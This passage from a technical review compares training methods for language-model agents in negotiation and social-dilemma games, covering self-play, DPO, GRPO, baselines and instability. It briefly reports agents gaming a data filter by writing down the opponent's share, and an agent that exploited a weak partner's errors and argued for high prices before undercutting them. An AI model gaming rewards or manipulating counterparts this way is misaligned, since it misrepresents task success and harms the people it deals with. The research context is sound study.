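and the second player's is $Y + \lambda X$. Changing $\lambda$ changes the kind of game. Take a deal worth 7 points to Alice and 4 to Bob. With $\lambda = 0$, the players are self-interested and earn 7 and 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the game is cooperative and both earn 11. With $\lambda = -1$, it is strictly competitive, and Alice earns 3 while Bob loses 3.

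In each round of training, Liao and colleagues had two copies of the model play 500 games. Each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's side. The model then trained only on the transcripts with above-average reward. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. Scores in self-play rose 14-fold in the self-interested game and 17-fold in the cooperative game.

| | Self-interested, before | Self-interested, after | Cooperative, before | Cooperative, after |
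|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Games with a valid deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Mean score per deal | about 5.9 | 6.0 | about 10.3 | 13.3 |

The last row is the mean score divided by the share of games with a deal. The self-interested agents made 14 times as many deals and earned nearly the same from each, so almost all of their gain came from making more deals. The cooperative agents made 13 times as many deals, and each was worth about 30 per cent more. The starting values are rough, because 6.8 per cent of 500 games is only 34 deals.

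The filter helps explain this. In the first round of the self-interested game, the average reward was only 0.4, so any transcript with at least one point passed. The model was therefore learning mostly from games that ended in a deal, whether or not the deal was good.

Few of the early failures in the self-interested game were due to invalid actions. The program ended a game after five errors in a row, which happened in 1 per cent of self-interested games and 22 per cent of cooperative ones. Most of the other failures occurred because the players submitted legal proposals that didn't match. They invented items, forgot their own values or contradicted what they had just agreed. In the self-interested game, GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged such inconsistencies in 27 per cent of messages before training and 6 per cent afterwards. In the cooperative game, the share fell from 24 to 4 per cent.

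The agents may have learned a little about bargaining too. In the self-interested game, the correlation between score and number of completed training rounds was 0.44 across all games and 0.34 among games that reached a deal. But the improvement among games that reached a deal disappeared when the agents played with people, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly learned to follow the instructions and keep track of the items.

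The method did not work under strict competition. Any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other an equal loss, which the losing player can avoid by submitting a proposal that doesn't match. Positive rewards were so rare that Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in deals with zero reward. The agents then learned to write down the opponent's share instead of their own. Two copies that both do this still submit matching proposals, so these games passed the filter. The agents made more and more deals with their own copies but did not improve against GPT-4 in 100 games per version.

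Ten rounds of self-play may have been more than the model needed. After one round of fine-tuning on GPT-4's nonzero-scoring games, GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 in the self-interested game and 11.3 in the cooperative one. Adding self-play raised these scores only to 5.8 and 11.4. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also outscored GPT-4, which averaged 4.3 and 8.8. This is less surprising given that GPT-4's averages include games that scored zero, which were left out of the training data.

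Imitation also needs some successes to start from. In preliminary tests, the open models Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B scored above zero too rarely to improve on the first round.

### Eight endings to one conversation

*GameTalk* compares all three approaches. For GRPO and DPO, the agent and its partner begin a conversation, and at one of the agent's turns the program copies the history into eight branches. The agent writes a new response in each branch, including its private reasoning, and all eight conversations continue to the end of the game. The update trains the agent only on those eight responses, using the final reward from each conversation.

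The eight responses are comparable because they all follow the same history with the same private information, so a lucky starting position can't make one look better than another. Luck after the fork still matters, because the program plays each branch only once. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it must play out eight endings to learn about a single turn. STaR instead picks the best of several complete conversations and trains on every turn.

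Conchello Vendrell and colleagues used three games: a round of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a conversation beforehand, the bargaining game over quantity and price, and a pricing game in which two sellers with the same costs repeatedly choose a price. In the pricing game, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the sellers split them if their prices are equal. If a unit costs 70 dollars to make and no one buys at 300, the sellers' combined profit is highest when both charge 185, but either would earn more by charging 184 while the other stays at 185.

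The score in the pricing game is normalized earnings. A score of 1 means the agent took the entire profit a monopolist could make, 0.5 is each seller's score under perfect cooperation, and a negative score means the agent sold at a loss. Bargaining power is 0.5 for a balanced deal and approaches 1 as the agent takes more of the gain.

| Training | Rock-Paper-Scissors wins | Normalized earnings | Bargaining power |
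|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

GRPO and DPO beat the untrained model in every game. STaR helped in Rock-Paper-Scissors but did little or nothing in the other two games. In the pricing game, the STaR agent's average profit fell from about $15,200 to $10,000, even though its normalized earnings rose slightly.

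Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that STaR did poorly because it learns only from good examples and may settle on the first pattern that works. That is plausible, but STaR also differed in training on whole conversations without forks, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

### Why did DPO do better than GRPO?

The explanation in *GameTalk* is that DPO compares outputs directly, while GRPO first reduces the comparison to one number per response and so loses information. This isn't convincing, because GRPO's numbers contain the same comparisons. Let $g_i$ be the change in the weights that would make response $i$ more likely, and $\bar r$ the average reward. Then

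$$\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

The left side is GRPO's update without the standard-deviation scaling, clipping or KL penalty. For every pair of responses, the right side moves the model towards the better one in proportion to the difference in their rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar result for GRPO with clipping when each response is graded as either right or wrong.

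DPO also sums over pairs, but it gives the most weight to those where the model doesn't yet rank the better response higher, and less once it does. This could well be an advantage, but it would come from the weighting, since both methods compare better and worse responses.

Experiments described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also support this conclusion. GRPO with two samples per prompt matched or beat GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. With two samples, GRPO's objective closely resembles DPO's.

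The settings may have mattered as much as the method. Both methods used $\beta = 0.1$, but in GRPO $\beta$ sets the strength of a separate penalty, while in DPO it scales the comparison itself. In preliminary tests of GRPO on a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the average reward from 1.10 to 1.30. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues kept the higher value because with the lower one the agent played scissors every time and ignored the conversation. That choice made sense for studying dialogue, but it may have worsened GRPO's results in the main comparison.

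All three methods used rewards for influencing the partner and sounding natural, in addition to the game's result. These extra rewards take many different values, so two branches almost never tie, and DPO can use nearly all of the 28 pairs in a group of eight. If the only reward were 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a group with four wins and four losses would have 16 usable pairs. DPO's lead might therefore be smaller with an outcome-only reward, although GRPO would lose information too.

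The ranking also depends on the measure. In the bargaining game, DPO earned a higher average reward than GRPO (329 against 176), but GRPO scored higher on a measure that compares the agent's payoff with its partner's (2.10 against 1.15).

The partner was another 3-billion-parameter Llama with fixed weights, and it was a poor negotiator. In one published conversation, the DPO agent is buying hiking boots that cost the seller 40 dollars a pair to make. The seller opens at 30 dollars, miscalculating that this leaves a small profit, and finally accepts 8.33 dollars each for 15 pairs, losing about 475 dollars on a deal it could have refused. DPO's lead in bargaining may partly reflect how well it learned to exploit such mistakes. In the pricing game, the DPO agent likewise learned to argue for high prices and then undercut them.

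We also can't tell how much of the difference is luck, because *GameTalk* doesn't report how results vary across runs with different random seeds. The untrained model's results in Rock-Paper-Scissors exactly match 10 wins, 13 draws and 9 losses in 32 games, the size of one evaluation batch. If the trained agents also played 32 games, a win rate of 72 per cent would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, far more than the gap between GRPO and DPO in that game. The gap in the pricing game is larger, but it may be there only because one agent happened to learn undercutting during its training run and the other didn't.

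The results suggest that learning from forked conversations worked much better than this version of STaR. It's still unclear whether DPO or GRPO works better, especially for larger models. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tried models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but couldn't train them on their single 48-gigabyte GPU.

### Fresh games or stored ones

GameTalk's version of DPO generates new conversations throughout training, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed collection. Using fresh data may matter more than the choice of loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that, on single-turn tasks, DPO with fresh data did slightly better than GRPO, and both did far better than DPO with stored data. Similarly, *Humanline* (2025) cites evidence that PPO, the policy-gradient method that GRPO simplifies, performs about as well as DPO when both train on stored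 data.

Other comparisons disagree about which method is better. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for another agent and reports success rates of 21 per cent with DPO and 18 per cent with GRPO. But *Programming by Backprop* (2025) found that GRPO worked better than DPO, and DPO much better than imitation, for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama to work out arithmetic programs. DPO used stored data in that study and GRPO used fresh data, so the result is consistent with the idea that fresh data is what matters. Neither task involved conversation between players.

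The closest comparison to GameTalk's comes from Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, a training environment built on dialogue games. In Taboo, for instance, one player describes a word without using certain forbidden words and the other guesses it. The score multiplies the share of games that the model plays validly by the average quality of its play in them. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were:

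| Training | Games used in training | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 |

These results almost reverse GameTalk's ranking of the methods. Imitation did best by far on the games used in training, and DPO made the imitation-trained model worse. GRPO improved the model less on those games but was the only method that helped on other games.

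Imitation had an important advantage over GRPO because the model copied about 7,000 successful games played by a wide range of other models, while GRPO had to learn from the model's own play. With imitation, the share of validly played games rose from 58.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the quality of play rose more, from 33 to 57. So imitation can teach skill as well as rule-following if the examples are good enough. DPO learned from stored games and treated every turn in a successful dialogue as good. Horst and colleagues also suspect that it made good responses less likely along with the bad ones.

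With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, imitation raised the score from 37.2 to 53.6 on the trained games and from 47.4 to 54.4 on the others. DPO again undid much of this improvement. GRPO was not run at that size because of the cost.

Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on a similar set of dialogue games, with the same type of score. Imitating successful games raised the score from 13.05 to 43.85 and the share of validly played games from 31 to 84 per cent. Everything Li tried afterwards changed the score much less or lowered it.

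DPO on whole dialogues reduced the score to 12.35, below the untrained model's. The agent began writing introductions before its moves, which broke the format of several games. Two whole dialogues differ in almost every sentence, so comparing them shows little about which differences mattered. Pairs that differed in a single response worked better. Li took good replies from Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, and made bad copies by repeating the previous guess or cutting the word short. Training on these pairs raised the overall score by 3.0 points in one set of evaluations and 1.5 in another.

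Li also tried a method similar to GameTalk's forks. The model played Wordle with two branches at each of the early turns, and DPO trained it to prefer the responses that led to better endings over those that led to worse ones. This gave only 77 pairs of responses. The score rose by 3.0 points in one set of evaluations and fell by 2.1 in the other, so it's not clear that the method helped.

In Li's first attempt at GRPO, two unrelated software faults prevented both the GRPO run and an extra round of imitation before it from changing any weights, although the GRPO log showed gradients as usual. Three evaluations therefore scored the same model, and the range of their scores, 43.35 to 44.09, gives a measure of the noise. After Li fixed both faults and repeated the two stages, the extra imitation lowered the score by 1.8 points and GRPO then raised it by 1.5.

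Imitation can also hurt a model that already plays well. When Li trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 700 successful games by other models, its score fell from 40.75 to 24.36. Training it on 303 of its own successful games instead lowered its score to 35.06.

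## Why does training become unstable, and what steadies it?

Piche and colleagues used an algorithm meant to encourage cooperation to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on Trust-and-Split. They ran the training eight times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the deals and the sampled words. In six runs the players learned to leave most of the coins to whoever valued them more, and in the other two both players ended up claiming all the coins. With the same settings on Olmo3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs ended in malformed text.

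Some of this instability comes from noise in the payoffs, and some comes from the other player learning at the same time. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Four causes

Training can become unstable because an agent's partner changes while the agent learns. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice gains a point if they match and loses one if they don't. Bob picks heads 70 per cent of the time, so heads earns Alice 0.4 points on average and tails loses her 0.4. Her update makes heads more likely, which is correct against Bob's current strategy. But Bob's update moves him towards tails, and once he picks heads only 30 per cent of the time, heads loses Alice 0.4 points on average. Two learners can keep adjusting to each other like this without settling. Playing more games before each update doesn't help much, because it only gives Alice a better estimate of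 how to play against Bob's current strategy, which is about to change.

Payoffs also depend on luck. Suppose both players claim all ten coins in every round of Trust-and-Split. Each round then pays 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. A player who gets the winning hand in seven of the ten rounds earns 365 and the other earns 185, although neither played better. If the baseline is the average of 275, training reinforces everything the lucky player wrote and discourages everything the unlucky one wrote. The other player's wording adds more noise. The program samples Bob's words at random, so he may answer the same message from Alice with "take them all" in one game and "let's split evenly" in another.

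Another problem is working out which tokens deserve credit for the payoff. Over ten rounds, each player writes ten messages and ten claims, or 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens each. If training uses only the total payoff, every token gets the same advantage. If Alice misreads a winning hand in round four and claims nothing, but still finishes 40 points above the baseline, the update makes her mistake more likely.

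Finally, agents with different average rewards may share one baseline. Suppose two agents with different roles average 0.2 and 0.8, and their rewards typically fall within 0.1 of those averages. If they supply equally many samples, the pooled baseline is 0.5. A reward of 0.3 is good for the weaker agent, but training discourages the output that earned it because it is below the baseline. Training also reinforces an output that earns the stronger agent 0.7, which is a poor result for that agent. Over very many samples these errors cancel, because pushing down all outputs in proportion to how often they occur leaves their probabilities unchanged. In a batch of a few dozen games they don't cancel, so the update is noisier.

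### What failure looks like

Often the reward rises and then falls back. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, observed this with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several small tasks, including Bandit (choosing between two options), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and Frozen Lake (crossing a slippery grid). In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved early and eventually collapsed. The tasks had no other player, so a partner whose behavior changes can't explain the results.

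The text became repetitive too, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap. Before training, the model generated varied reasons for preferring Dragon or Phoenix. After 150 updates, it mostly wrote that it would pick Dragon, in nearly the same words each time. Over 200 updates, the average length of its reasoning in this task fell from 66 tokens to about 18.

Dragon was the better choice because it gave a reward of 1 a quarter of the time, or 0.25 on average, while Phoenix always gave 0.15. So repetitive reasoning can accompany correct play. The risk is that an agent which always does the same thing produces no alternatives to learn from and has little to fall back on if a later update goes wrong.

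*RAGEN* identifies some warning signs. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards among attempts from the same starting position dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The size of the gradient also spiked around step 90, and recovery was unlikely after such spikes. A falling spread is ambiguous, though, because it also occurs when an agent has mastered the task, and the agent in this run was playing almost perfectly when the spread fell.

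When rewards differ only slightly, GRPO's scaling turns those differences into large advantages, which can destabilize training. Piche and colleagues avoid this by dividing all rewards by a constant instead.

Training can also fail by making the policy too random. In the Olmo3 runs, the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next token is, rose sharply after about 400 training steps, and the outputs became malformed. Piche and colleagues had reused the prompt and settings chosen for Qwen, so the failure may be due more to those settings than to Olmo3. Still, the runs show that settings that work for one model can fail completely on another of the same size.

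The unsuccessful Qwen runs went differently. In Trust-and-Split and in Split No-Comm, a game about dividing items without messages, two of the eight runs finished at the reward for greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one run was unstable. These runs also eventually developed a mismatch between the program that generates the text and the one that computes the updates. The two should assign the same probability to each token, but they can disagree, partly because the generating program may be using slightly older weights. Piche and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2. In the failing runs, the probabilities diverged anyway. The updates got worse, the language drifted and the agents stopped following the output format. Each formatting failure led to retries, which slowed the games and left time for fewer updates.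 Since the mismatch took time to appear, it may not explain why the agents became greedy.

### Comparing games with the same deal

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to compare games in which the players had the same luck. Piche and colleagues play $K$ complete games with each random seed, so that all $K$ have the same sequence of hands. They then estimate the advantage at turn $t$ of game $k$ as

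$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k} G_t^{(m)},$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return, meaning the sum of rewards from turn $t$ onwards with later rewards counting for less. The baseline is the average return at the same turn in the other games. It leaves out game $k$, so an output doesn't affect the standard by which training judges it.

Suppose four games with a favorable deal give Alice returns of 280, 300, 320 and 340. If each game's baseline is the average return of the other three, the game that returned 280 has a baseline of 320 and an advantage of −40, and the game that returned 340 has a baseline of 300 and an advantage of +40. If the whole batch averaged 250 because other deals were less favorable, a batch baseline would give even the game that returned 280 an advantage of +30.

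The method doesn't remove all the noise, because Bob's words still vary from game to game. The conversations diverge after the first few messages, so by round seven the four games may have little in common except the hands. Alice might face a friendly Bob in one and an angry Bob in another.

A fairer comparison would fork the conversation at every turn, as *GameTalk* did at a single turn, but this takes too much compute. In Trust-and-Split, each player writes 20 responses per game. Eight continuations from each of those 20 points would require 8 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 1,680 responses from the agent, while eight complete games require 160. If most of a training run's 48 hours goes into generating text, the fairer method would take about three weeks. The number of responses grows with the square of the number of turns, and the prompts also get longer as the conversation goes on.

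The baseline can also be a value function, but Piche and colleagues cite evidence that its predictions are often unreliable in language-model training. In *RAGEN*, PPO, which uses a value function, collapsed later than GRPO in Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was steadier in Frozen Lake. *RAGEN* suggests this is because random slips in Frozen Lake make future rewards hard to predict. A partner's unpredictable replies could cause the same difficulty.

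Piche and colleagues tested their design by removing one component at a time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over three runs.

| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| Without same-seed baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| Without past versions | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |

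Without the same-seed baseline, the reward in Trust-and-Split was 27.0, close to the 27.5 that two greedy players earn. Piche and colleagues attribute the low reward to stalled learning, since the agents stayed close to the untrained model. The baseline made little difference in Split No-Comm, probably because both players can see all the values and the items are worth the same in total to each of them, so luck matters less. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no random deal, so the two methods are equivalent there.

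### Crediting each turn for what follows it

The return $G_t$ also helps assign credit, because a message in round eight gets no credit or blame for rewards from rounds one to seven. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 through self-play in Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. None of these games has free-form messages.

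If $r_j^{p,i}$ is the reward of the player in role $p$ at turn $j$ of game $i$, the return and advantage at turn $k$ are

$$R_k^{p,i} = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j^{p,i}, \qquad A_k^{p,i} = R_k^{p,i} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p),$$

where $\mathbf{R}^p$ contains all the returns for that role. The method first adds up the rewards and then subtracts the average. An earlier version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards did this in the opposite order, which causes problems when games differ in length.

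Suppose one game has two turns with rewards 0 and 1, and another has six turns with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average reward per turn is 0.25. If training subtracts this average from each reward before adding them up, the first turn of the short game gets +0.5 and the first turn of the long one gets −0.5 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). The longer game is penalized even though both games earned the same total reward. Adding the rewards first gives both opening turns a return of 1 and therefore the same advantage. The order would matter a great deal in negotiations, where some agreements take longer to reach than others.

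*MARSHAL* averages returns across all turns, which creates a smaller problem of its own. Suppose every game of Mini Hanabi is played perfectly and earns one point on each of four turns. The returns are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their average is 2.5, so the advantages fall from +1.5 on the first turn to −1.5 on the last, even though every move was perfect. Piche and colleagues avoid this by comparing each turn only with the same turn in other games.

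Yuan and colleagues also use a separate average for each role. This makes sense in Tic-Tac-Toe, where the first player has an advantage, but it should change little in Mini Hanabi, where both players get the same score. They tested both features by removing them. The scores below are for agents playing the game they trained on, and higher scores are better.

| Game and role | Full method | Without turn-level credit | Without separate averages |
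|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, moving first | 75.3 | 74.6 | 82.7 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, moving second | 32.1 | 24.2 | 31.2 |
| Kuhn Poker, moving first | 79.0 | 92.5 | 75.4 |
| Kuhn Poker, moving second | 22.5 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |

These results are mixed, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that both features are essential. Turn-level credit seems to have hurt the first player in Kuhn Poker considerably. Tic-Tac-Toe gives its own reward only at the end of the game, so every turn has the same return apart from extra rewards for format and length, and it's hard to see how turn-level credit could have helped much. The evidence for both features is stronger in games the agents had not trained on, though some of those scores also rose when a feature was removed.

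### Separate baselines for unequal agents

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, analyze what a shared baseline does to the size of the updates. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation used for all agents, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ those of agent $k$'s own rewards. If $g_k$ is the agent's gradient for one output and $z_k$ is the part that doesn't depend on the reward, then

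$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_k\|^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \Delta_k.$$

The last term reflects any correlation between the rewards and the size of $z_k$, and Feng and colleagues find that it is usually small. The fraction matters most, and it grows when an agent's average reward is far from the shared average or when its rewards vary much more than the other agents'.

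If the agents that average 0.2 and 0.8 each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and contribute equally many samples, the pooled variance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the fraction is (0.01 + 0.09)/0.10 = 1 for each agent. The updates are therefore no larger than usual, but nine tenths of their expected squared size comes from the gap between the agents' averages, and only one tenth from differences between an agent's own good and bad outputs.

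Gradient size becomes a problem when one agent acts less often. If the stronger agent supplies nine samples out of ten, the pooled mean is 0.74 and the pooled variance is 0.0424. The fraction is then about 0.3 for the stronger agent and 7.1 for the weaker one. The weaker agent's gradients are typically about 2.7 times as large as they would be with its own baseline.

The remedy is to give each agent its own mean and standard deviation:

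$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The fraction is then 1 for every agent, and the gap between agents no longer contributes anything.

Feng and colleagues tested this on teams of cooperating models. In one task, a solver and a verifier worked on mathematics problems. In the other, a verifier, a search agent and an answering agent looked up information to answer questions. Team members shared a final reward, but their average rewards could still differ because they acted in different runs and with different frequency. With ordinary GRPO, the gradients of all three agents in the search team had large spikes, especially the search agent's. Separate baselines made the gradients much smoother.

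Using separate baselines instead of ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 57.6 to 60.8 per cent in mathematics and from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent in search, averaged over two model sizes with both shared and separate weights. Feng and colleagues report these as relative gains of 5.6 and 15.2 per cent. Most of the improvement in search comes from one setup, in which three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models had separate weights. With ordinary GRPO, this team learned never to call the search agent and reached 28.0 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent with separate baselines. In the other three search setups, the gain was between about 1 and 2.4 percentage points.

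In the team that failed, giving each agent only its own mean raised accuracy to 39.1 per cent, while giving each agent only its own standard deviation raised accuracy to 42.9 per cent. Differences in spread may therefore matter more than differences in average. This is relevant to bargaining games, where one role can have much more at stake than the other. But all of these teams were cooperative, and Feng and colleagues note that their method doesn't solve credit assignment across agents and turns.

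### Skipping situations that teach nothing

When all the games in a group earn the same reward, the group gives the agent no information about the task, but the KL penalty and, in some systems, an entropy bonus for varied outputs still change the model. Leaving such groups out can make training more stable. In *RAGEN*, keeping only the 75 per cent of starting positions with the most varied rewards extended stable PPO training on Frozen Lake from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping only half prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less.

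*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each update came from the task and how much came from the KL penalty and entropy bonus. The task's contribution grew with the spread of the rewards, while the other stayed about the same size. The paper's filter ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total. With PPO and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the filter raised the peak success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent in Frozen Lake. With GRPO, success rose from 12.1 to 21.1 per cent in Sokoban but fell from 70.9 to 67.9 per cent in Frozen Lake.

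The filter treats varied rewards as a sign that the agent's choices matter. When *RAGEN-2* made movement in Frozen Lake more random, the filter's benefit disappeared at randomness levels of 80 to 100 per cent. The same could happen in a negotiation. A filter might select the deals in which Bob's replies vary most, even if Alice has little effect on them. Using the same random seed within each group would remove the variation due to the hands but not that due to Bob.

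### What a KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty preserves an agent's language much better than its strategy. Suppose the reference model claims all ten coins one time in ten. An agent that always claims ten adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the divergence in each round. Replacing a 50-token message with gibberish, when the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a thousand, adds about 345, which is 150 times as much.

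The penalty can also be too weak to matter much. In the loss function that Piche and colleagues use, the penalty pushes down tokens that the trained model favors more than the reference model does. The strength of that push is at most the penalty coefficient, which is 0.001 in Trust-and-Split. Rewards there are divided by 100, so a result 40 points above the baseline pushes with a strength of 0.4. The Olmo3 runs used the same settings and produced malformed text despite the penalty.

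Nor does a KL penalty ensure that the agent pays attention to what it reads. *RAGEN-2* describes a failure called template collapse, in which the reasoning looks varied but has little to do with the input. The paper separates the variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the total variety of responses, $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety among responses to the same input $X$, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the response depends on the input. Suppose Alice holds either rock or scissors, with equal probability, and has four possible messages. If she picks any of the four at random regardless of her hand, the total variety is 2 bits, and Bob learns nothing about her hand. If she picks at random between two messages for rock and between the other two for scissors, the total is still 2 bits, but Bob learns 1 bit about her hand.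 A monitor that measures only $H(Z\mid X)$ would score the uninformative messages higher, at 2 bits instead of 1.

To detect template collapse, *RAGEN-2* computes how probable each piece of reasoning is given each prompt in the batch, then checks whether the prompt that actually produced it gives the highest probability. Across training runs, the best measure of this kind correlated with final performance at 0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. This makes the best measure useful, but far from reliable as a warning sign. Changing the strength of the KL penalty affected entropy more than it affected how much the reasoning depended on the prompt.

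The paper argues that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus can both erase this dependence, because they act on every input alike. The argument is more convincing for the entropy bonus, because the KL penalty holds the model close to a reference model that does respond to its input, which should preserve some of that responsiveness. The preliminary tests of *GameTalk* support this, since its agent ignored the conversation and always played scissors only when the penalty was weak. However, removing the penalty in *RAGEN* raised peak performance and delayed the collapse. A penalty strong enough to preserve useful behavior may also prevent the agent from learning better behavior.

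### When the partner is the problem

More accurate updates don't stop the partner from changing, and in a social dilemma they can lead more reliably to a bad result. Piche and colleagues ran their method with the same-seed baseline and the pool of past versions, but without the Advantage Alignment term, which accounts for the other player's learning. The agents became greedy in all three runs of each game. The average reward was 29.0 in Trust-and-Split and 83.5 in Split No-Comm, with little variation between runs. The same-seed baseline, turn-level credit, separate baselines and filtering reduce noise, but they don't change what the agent has an incentive to learn.

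Freezing the partner keeps it from changing during training, but the agent may then overfit to it. When Yuan and colleagues trained an agent on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert, it scored somewhat worse in that game than the self-play agent and exactly zero in all five other games. These zeros look more like a breakdown in the agent's outputs than weak strategy.

A pool of past versions only reduces the movement. In the game of heads and tails, suppose Bob now picks heads 30 per cent of the time, while his past versions averaged 50 per cent. If Alice plays half her games against the pool, she loses an average of 0.2 points when she picks heads, instead of 0.4. She still adapts to the current Bob, but she overreacts less. A KL penalty can have a similar effect by slowing changes in both players' strategies.

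In Split No-Comm, removing the pool lowered the average reward from 111.4 to 82.7, almost exactly what greedy players earn. The standard deviation across the three runs without it was only 0.2, so all three must have ended close to that level. If a quarter of runs normally fail, as in the eight full runs, the chance of all three failing is about 1.6 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. In Trust-and-Split, the runs without the pool averaged 42.1, slightly higher than with it, and varied less. Piche and colleagues don't explain why the pool was necessary in one game and not the other, and three runs are too few to tell whether it did any harm in Trust-and-Split.

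A pool also contains only partners the agent has already met. Training with it prepares Alice for the ways Bob used to play, but doesn't teach her how her own behavior will change what Bob learns next.

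## Can training in social dilemmas produce cooperation that is not exploited?

Agents trained only on their own scores tend to become greedy in social dilemmas. Training them on the combined score makes them cooperate, but a greedy partner can then exploit them. An algorithm called Advantage Alignment has produced language-model agents that cooperate with each other and lose little to greedy ones, though so far only in two-player games and with one model, Qwen-2.5.

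### How agents become greedy

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. They used multi-agent GRPO, in which each player learns from its own score and treats the other as part of the environment. All the models ended up earning the reward for greedy play in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models rose above that level for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and climbed straight to it. The average reward of the Llama and Gemma models there rose as they became greedy, so a rising reward curve doesn't show that agents are learning to cooperate.

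By the end of training, the agents in Split No-Comm claimed as much as possible of every item, even items worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then claimed all ten coins anyway, so a lack of information doesn't explain their failure to cooperate.

Garcia Segura and colleagues got the same result with a smaller model and a different algorithm. They used PPO to train pairs of 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. Both agents ended up defecting, each averaging 1.00 point per round.

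A little algebra shows why the gradient pushes this way. Take the payoffs that Piche and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose Bob cooperates with probability $p$. In a single round, Alice expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$ from defecting. Defecting is better by $p + 1$, whatever $p$ is, and a more cooperative Bob makes the push towards defection stronger. But in self-play Bob has the same weights as Alice, so he becomes more likely to defect too. When both cooperate with probability $p$, each earns an average of

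$$1 + 3p - p^2,$$

which is 2.89 at $p = 0.9$, 2.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 at $p = 0$. Every update improves Alice's reward against Bob as he was, and yet both players end up worse off because Bob has changed as well. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, gives the same basic explanation for single-round dilemmas: independent learners tend to defect because defecting is often the best move whatever the other player does.

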